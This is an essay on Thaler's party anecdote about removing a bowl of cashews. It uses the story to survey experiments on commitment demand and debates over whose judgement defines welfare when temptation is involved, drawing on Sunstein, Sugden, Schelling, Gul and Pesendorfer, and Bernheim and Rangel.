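The experiment in Krawczyk and Woźny (2017), *An experiment on temptation and attitude towards paternalism*, more closely resembled what happened at Thaler's party, because somebody else removed the option and the person who lost it could give them money as thanks. Krawczyk and Woźny offered 199 people in Warsaw a free lunch of either a burger or turkey. In an earlier survey, other people had rated the burger as more tempting and the turkey as healthier.

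Each participant set a menu for someone else: burger only, turkey only, or a free choice. Each also received 5 zloty, about one euro, and decided how much to give the person who had set a menu for them, depending on which menu that person had picked. The experimenters tripled these gifts.

On average, people paid most for a free choice, and about two-thirds gave one to others. But the 20.6 per cent who committed themselves to a particular dish for a future lunch paid an average of 0.6 zloty less for a free choice than for whichever single-dish menu they rewarded more. The others paid 0.14 zloty more for the free choice.

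Krawczyk and Woźny take this as evidence for Gul and Pesendorfer's theory over Strotz's. They argue that a person ruled by immediate desires would resent losing the burger at lunchtime and wouldn't pay for its removal. This assumes that those desires already ruled people when they decided on the rewards, which the experiment can't confirm. Also, 12.6 per cent of participants imposed the burger on someone else, which is hard to see as protection from temptation. Krawczyk and Woźny accept that some people may simply like restrictions, but they think this is rare.

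The share of people who accept commitment may also depend on how researchers measure it. Suchy and Toussaert (2024), in *How Robust is Commitment Demand?*, found more than 50 economic studies that measured this share, with rates from 11 to 93 per cent. The rates tended to be highest when people ranked menus, lower when they chose directly, and lowest when they had to put a price on commitment. The studies differ in many other ways, so Suchy and Toussaert planned to use all three methods, twice each, with the same people, who would choose between seven versions of a food-ordering website.

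Merone, Suchy and Toussaert (2025), in *Multidimensional Temptation*, registered a related trial with a target of 400 Oxford students. The students, who are trying to limit meat and refined carbohydrates, rank all seven menus that can be made from three kinds of meal. The rankings can show whether two temptations together are worse than the stronger one alone, as in the example of the cashews and the crisps.

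Giving to charity can also be a temptation. *Giving as a Self-Control Problem* (Figueroa, Mol and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment with 1,400 people. An emotional video made people give more to charity, but people also avoided it more than unemotional videos. Figueroa and colleagues interpret some of this avoidance as commitment by people who foresaw that the video would move them. People who avoided the video could still give.

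People can also misjudge how much protection from temptation they need. Ek and Samahita (2023), in *Too much commitment?*, gave people a tedious online task with YouTube videos as the temptation, and sold them a device that removed the videos only some of the time. This let them see how people who had paid for removal coped when the videos stayed. A significant share had overestimated their need because they were too pessimistic about how they would perform when tempted. But in an earlier version of the study, Ek and Samahita (2022) reported that people who committed too little lost more in total than people who committed too much.

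Present bias, the extra weight people give to the present, is also a poor predictor of who asks for commitment. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), a field study of loans, reports results consistent with earlier evidence that the two are only weakly linked. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory allows for this, because a person's preference for commitment and their ability to resist can vary independently. Someone who nearly always resists the cashews may still want the bowl gone because resisting is exhausting. Another person may regularly finish the bowl but not ask for its removal, because they don't expect to finish it next time.

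## Whether the guests were better off, and by whose standard

The guests told Thaler they were glad he had removed the cashews, and he believed them. But they said so after the bowl was gone, and a minute earlier they had been reaching for the nuts. It isn't obvious that their view afterward is the right standard for judging what he did to them while they were eating.

### The guests' own judgement

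Thaler and Sunstein think the guests were better off. They use "nudge" to mean a change in how options are presented that leaves people free to choose any of them, and that aims to make people "better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which picks the route but leaves the destination to the driver. He admits that this is a mild form of paternalism, because it assumes the device's route is better than the driver's own. On this view, the guests wanted to enjoy their dinner and were about to spoil it, so Thaler helped them get what they wanted rather than imposing his own idea of a good evening.

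In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), the economist Robert Sugden argues that the phrase "as judged by themselves" covers two different standards. One is what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. The other is a preference that people really have and still acknowledge while acting against it. Sugden accepts that the cashew case meets the second standard. On the most natural reading, he says, the guests wanted to stop even as they ate, and their thanks confirmed it.

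Sugden objects that Thaler and Sunstein use stories like the cashew one to justify nudges in quite different cases. He imagines Bill, who eats a high-fat diet for years and believes it is sensible. Bill may be wrong about the risk to his heart, but he isn't trying to resist the food. An expert who steers him towards salad is therefore overruling his judgement rather than helping him act on it.

Sunstein replies that struggles like the guests' are common. He asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, such as eating too much or saving too little, and 70 per cent agreed that they did. The survey was quick, as Sunstein says, and the question was very broad. Someone could agree because they save too little and still not want the nuts taken away.

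A harder problem for Sunstein is that people often like whatever they end up with. In his example, an employer enrols Mary in a cheap health plan, and she likes it and keeps it. She would also have liked and kept an expensive plan if she had started in one. Sunstein concedes that the employer can't use Mary's own judgement to choose between the plans, and that somebody has to look directly at what is good for her. Similarly, the guests' thanks would be weaker evidence that removing the cashews made them better off if they would also have thanked Thaler for refilling the bowl.

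### Whose side to take

The economist Thomas Schelling was less sure that an outsider can always tell which judgement is a person's own. In *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), he describes people as behaving as if they had two selves that take turns being in charge.

Schelling invents a case in which siding with one self is easy. A man will suffer severe pain for five minutes, and then for another 25 unless he presses a button. If he presses it, the same thing happens every day until he gets through a full half-hour. Schelling thinks most people would press the button every time. If he were the victim, he would want a friend to disconnect the button, and "afterwards I would thank you."

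He also imagines people swearing a public oath that authorises anyone to stop them, by force if necessary, from emptying a dish of peanuts. Anyone who stepped in might hope for a reward out of "later gratitude". The person restrained at midnight may be so pleased by morning that he sends away the civil-liberties lawyer who has come to defend him.

But Schelling doesn't think the self who makes the resolutions is always right. As a boy, he admired a polar explorer who had toughened himself against the cold, so he decided to sleep with one blanket too few. The boy who made this decision every evening was calm and far-sighted, but he was also warm, and the boy who woke up cold every night cursed him. As an adult, Schelling still didn't know whether the warm boy had been right.

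Schelling sympathises with the heart patient who breaks a diet and wishes he hadn't. He finds it harder to take sides when people starving themselves out of vanity give up for an evening and enjoy a good meal with friends. The two cases differ in what the competing selves want, not in which self is calmer. The cashews are a fairly easy case by that test, because the same guest who wants the nuts will later sit down to dinner without an appetite. But this test requires an outsider to decide which aims are worth supporting, and Thaler and Sunstein wanted to leave that to the guests.

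### Choice as the only evidence

Gul and Pesendorfer give the guest one stable ranking of menus, so they don't have to choose between two sets of preferences. If an evening without the bowl ranks higher, the guest is better off without it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, argue that economists who believe in changing preferences can't honestly reach this conclusion. Suppose the guest at 7:15 and the guest at 7:30 want different things. Many economists would side with the earlier guest. Gul and Pesendorfer cite a study that concluded high cigarette taxes would benefit smokers, judged by their initial preferences. Smokers today might vote against the tax, and the self who would gain from it is, in Gul and Pesendorfer's words, "long dead". An economist could instead require that every self gain. Removing the nuts then fails the test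 because the guest at 7:30 loses, and it would fail even if the guest had asked for it in advance.

An advantage of their own theory is that its claims about welfare are also predictions about what people will choose. If the theory implies that guests are better off without the bowl, then guests given the choice should have it removed, and the theory is wrong about any who refuse.

The two approaches can disagree about welfare even when they agree about behaviour. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a compulsory pension that pays no interest, and a worker who would save more than the pension requires anyway. They choose the numbers so that their model and the beta-delta model predict the same spending. In the beta-delta model, the pension only makes the worker poorer, because it pays less than ordinary savings and doesn't change what the worker can spend today at the margin. In Gul and Pesendorfer's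 model, the pension also stops the worker from spending some money now, so there is less temptation to resist, and the worker gains if the interest rate is low enough. To find out which model was right, an economist would have to see whether the worker chose to have the pension, because the worker's spending would be the same in both.

Gul and Pesendorfer defended the reliance on choice more generally in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay against the enthusiasm for brain scans and psychology in economics. They accept that such research can be useful to economists, as the Noahpinion blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) notes. But they argue that it cannot refute an economic theory, because economic theories are about choices, not the brain. The economist Burkhard Schipper replied that standard economics is "incomplete" if choice is its only foundation,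 because it has content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

The rule is demanding. In the version of the story Thaler usually tells, his guests never chose between menus, so a strict follower of Gul and Pesendorfer can only guess which menu they would have chosen.

Asking the guests at the table might not have revealed whether they were better off without the cashews. Gul and Pesendorfer's many-period model allows the assumption that only immediate consumption is tempting. Under that assumption, a guest can eat one handful while asking the host to take away the rest, which is roughly what Shefrin says happened. But Noor (2005), in *Temptation, Welfare and Revealed Preference*, objects that the prospect of later indulgence can be tempting too. A dieter may pass up a salad restaurant for one that serves burgers, and addicts who say they want treatment often stop taking the medication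 that would keep them off alcohol or heroin. If Noor is right, a guest who would be better off without the bowl might still refuse the host's offer to remove it.

Noor suggests looking instead at choices made long in advance. Distant temptations are easier to resist, so as the delay grows, a person's choices should come closer to what they think best. This would favour the judgement of the guest who plans the evening a month ahead over that of the guest at the table. Schelling's example of the cold nights gives a reason to doubt this, since it is easy to be brave about something far off.

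A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen (1998) also provides some awkward evidence. Workers chose a snack for delivery a week later, and they were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungrier, even with the delivery time held constant. So how they felt when choosing affected their choice, though the snack was a week away.

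### Counting only the choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the standard without assuming that people choose consistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, distinguish the options on a menu from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day or the way a waiter describes the dishes. They then propose this rule:

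x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is also available, under any condition that counts.

For someone who always chooses consistently, this gives the same answers as standard theory. Where choices conflict, it leaves the options unranked.

We can apply the rule to the guests at 7:15 and again at 7:30, assuming that by 7:30 temptation had made eating all the nuts their first choice instead of their last. The table shows what they would pick from each pair.

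| Options | Choice at 7:15 | Choice at 7:30 | Better option under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more nuts or all the nuts | No more | All | Neither |
| A few more or all the nuts | A few | All | Neither |
| A few more or no more nuts | A few | A few | A few |

The first row shows Thaler's intervention, which replaced all the nuts with no more nuts. The rule doesn't determine whether that was an improvement, but it does rank a small bowl above an empty table.

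Even this modest result depends on which choices count. The far-sighted guest who refuses the first nut seems to choose none over a few, but does so only because stopping later would be too hard. For this sort of reason, Bernheim and Rangel suggest that economists might leave out choices that people make in stages and count only those that settle everything at once, as the table does.

We can judge whether Thaler made the guests better off only by setting aside one of the two moments. He made them better off if only their choice at 7:15 counts, and worse off if only their choice at 7:30 does. Bernheim and Rangel describe a case for each. The earlier choice is free of the impulses that undermine self-control, but perhaps a person properly appreciates how good the nuts are only at the table.

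Bernheim and Rangel show why asking the guests which of their choices should count doesn't settle the matter. The guests would have to answer at some particular time, and if they answered in advance, they would be as far from temptation as when they made the earlier choice. Their answer would be another choice made under particular conditions, and someone could ask whether it should count too.

Bernheim and Rangel prefer to set a choice aside only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. American visitors to Britain sometimes look the wrong way and step in front of a car, which doesn't show that they wanted to be hit. If the guests were eating without noticing how much, as Thaler and Sunstein suggest, their choice at 7:30 was a similar mistake and Thaler did them a favour. If they knowingly kept eating, as Shefrin says, there was no misunderstanding to correct. Bernheim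 and Rangel then have less reason to disregard the choice to eat, even though this is the version of the story in which the guests beg for help. But begging is also a choice, or close to one, and the guests made it at the table, which suggests that the conflict was never simply between what they wanted earlier and what they wanted later.

### No rational guest inside

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reject an assumption that many of these attempts share. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they say that behavioural economists tend to picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, so that the economist's job is to work out what the agent wants. They argue that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

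"Preference purification and the inner rational agent" asks the reader to imagine SuperReasoner, who is like an ordinary man called Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Joe is more likely to take the cream cake in a cafeteria if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner knows everything about cake and can resist it if he wants to, but none of that determines how much he wants it. If his desire for the cake also depends on where it is, then removing Joe's errors doesn't uncover a fixed preference.

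This is a good argument against claiming to know what people "really" want when they have never thought about it. It is weaker when applied to the guests, who had a view about the nuts and expressed it. When a guest says while eating that he wishes he could stop, the economist doesn't need to find a rational agent inside him to learn this preference.

Sugden's own standard is opportunity. In his 2004 article *The Opportunity Criterion*, he argued that it is good for people to have more options, whether or not their preferences are consistent. By this standard, taken literally, removing the cashews was a loss, even though the guests were thankful. Sugden has two decent answers to this. The guests could still walk into the kitchen, as he notes, so they lost very little opportunity. And a host who offers to take the bowl away gives them the extra option of an evening without nuts. But Sugden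 can't easily praise a host who destroys the nuts without asking, even if everyone is delighted.

### Whether accepting a restriction helps

Field studies give mixed results on whether people who accept restrictions benefit from them. If they reliably did, a host could just ask the guests whether they wanted the cashews removed, and these questions would matter less.

Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines and surveyed 1,777 of its current and former clients. They offered 710 of them an account that locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, so a standard saver had no reason to want it, but 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, average balances in the group offered the account had grown by 81 percentage points more than in the control group.

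This is impressive, since the average includes everyone who turned the account down. It shows that the lock helped people save, but not whether it made them better off, because saving more meant spending less on other things, and the study didn't measure what people had given up.

Mariana Carrera and colleagues (2022) found a reason to doubt that people who accept commitments know what they are doing. They studied 1,248 members of a gym. One choice was between $80 for certain and $80 only if the member went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The second offer's only possible advantage is as a way to make oneself go, and about half of the members took it. People who got such contracts did exercise more.

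The researchers also offered contracts that paid only if the member went to the gym *less* often. About half of those who had accepted a contract for more visits also accepted one for fewer. It is unlikely that so many people wanted help with both, so some probably misjudged what the contract was worth or just liked the sound of it. When the researchers made members more aware of their self-control problems, demand for the contracts fell. Carrera and colleagues estimated that offering the contracts made members worse off overall, but the estimate depends on their model and on treating the members' far-sighted preferences as the correct ones.

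Anett John (2020) offered savers in the Philippines an account that required regular deposits and let them set their own penalty for missing one. About 27 per cent accepted. Average savings rose, but 55 per cent of the people who opened an account broke their commitment and paid the penalty. John argues that they knew they had a self-control problem but underestimated it, so they chose penalties too small to keep them saving, and would have done better with a larger penalty or none.

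The same could have happened with the cashews. If the guests had gone into the pantry to eat them, they would have spoiled their dinner and been embarrassed as well.

So consent is some evidence that a restriction will help, but not proof.

### When someone else takes the bowl

Thaler restricted his guests' choices, whereas the savers and gym members restricted their own. People can react badly when someone else restricts them, even if they lose almost nothing.

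In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), one participant had 120 points and decided how many to pass to a second participant, who received double that number. Beforehand, the second participant could either require a transfer of at least 10 points or leave the first one free to choose. Participants left free to choose passed 23 points on average, while those facing the minimum passed 17.5. The rule removed only transfers below 10 points, which most people weren't going to make, but it still made them less generous. Many saw it as a sign of distrust.

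The minimum protected the person who imposed it, so the resentment is understandable. A host who removes the nuts for the guests' sake might get a warmer reaction. But Thaler had also cooked the dinner and wanted people to eat it. His guests could have taken the removal as a comment on their greed. They didn't, which suggests they already agreed with him. Krawczyk and Woźny's lunch experiment supports this, since people who had chosen to commit themselves were less willing than others to reward someone for leaving them a free choice. If the guests in Rochester differed as much as the diners in Warsaw, Thaler probably helped some of them and made others worse off, and those others may have been too polite to say so.

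Asking first would have dealt with this. Consent given beforehand also can't be a product of the restriction, whereas Mary's satisfaction with her health plan comes from having been put in it. But people consent before they know how things will turn out, and more than half of John's savers agreed to an arrangement that then cost them money. People may also withhold consent for bad reasons. A guest who asks the host to remove the bowl has to admit to having no willpower and takes the nuts away from everyone else, so many people would rather keep quiet and be relieved when somebody else does it.

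When the guests thanked Thaler, they had the advantage of knowing how things had turned out. But they had already stopped eating, so their thanks don't reflect their earlier wish for another handful. Schelling's button example is more persuasive because he would welcome the friend's help beforehand and be grateful afterwards. He also hopes that he would disconnect the button himself even during the pain. Sunstein, too, is most confident about nudges that people welcome both before and after.

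The guests' thanks seem good enough in the case of the cashews, because very little was at stake and any guest who disagreed could have gone to the pantry. Someone who locks up another person's savings, or physically restrains them from eating peanuts, should get consent first, because a mistake would do more harm and the person couldn't undo it. Thaler could also have easily obtained better evidence than the thanks by inviting the same guests back and asking them at the door whether they wanted cashews on the table. They would have been deciding whether to have the option before it tempted them, and they would have known from experience what each kind of evening was like.
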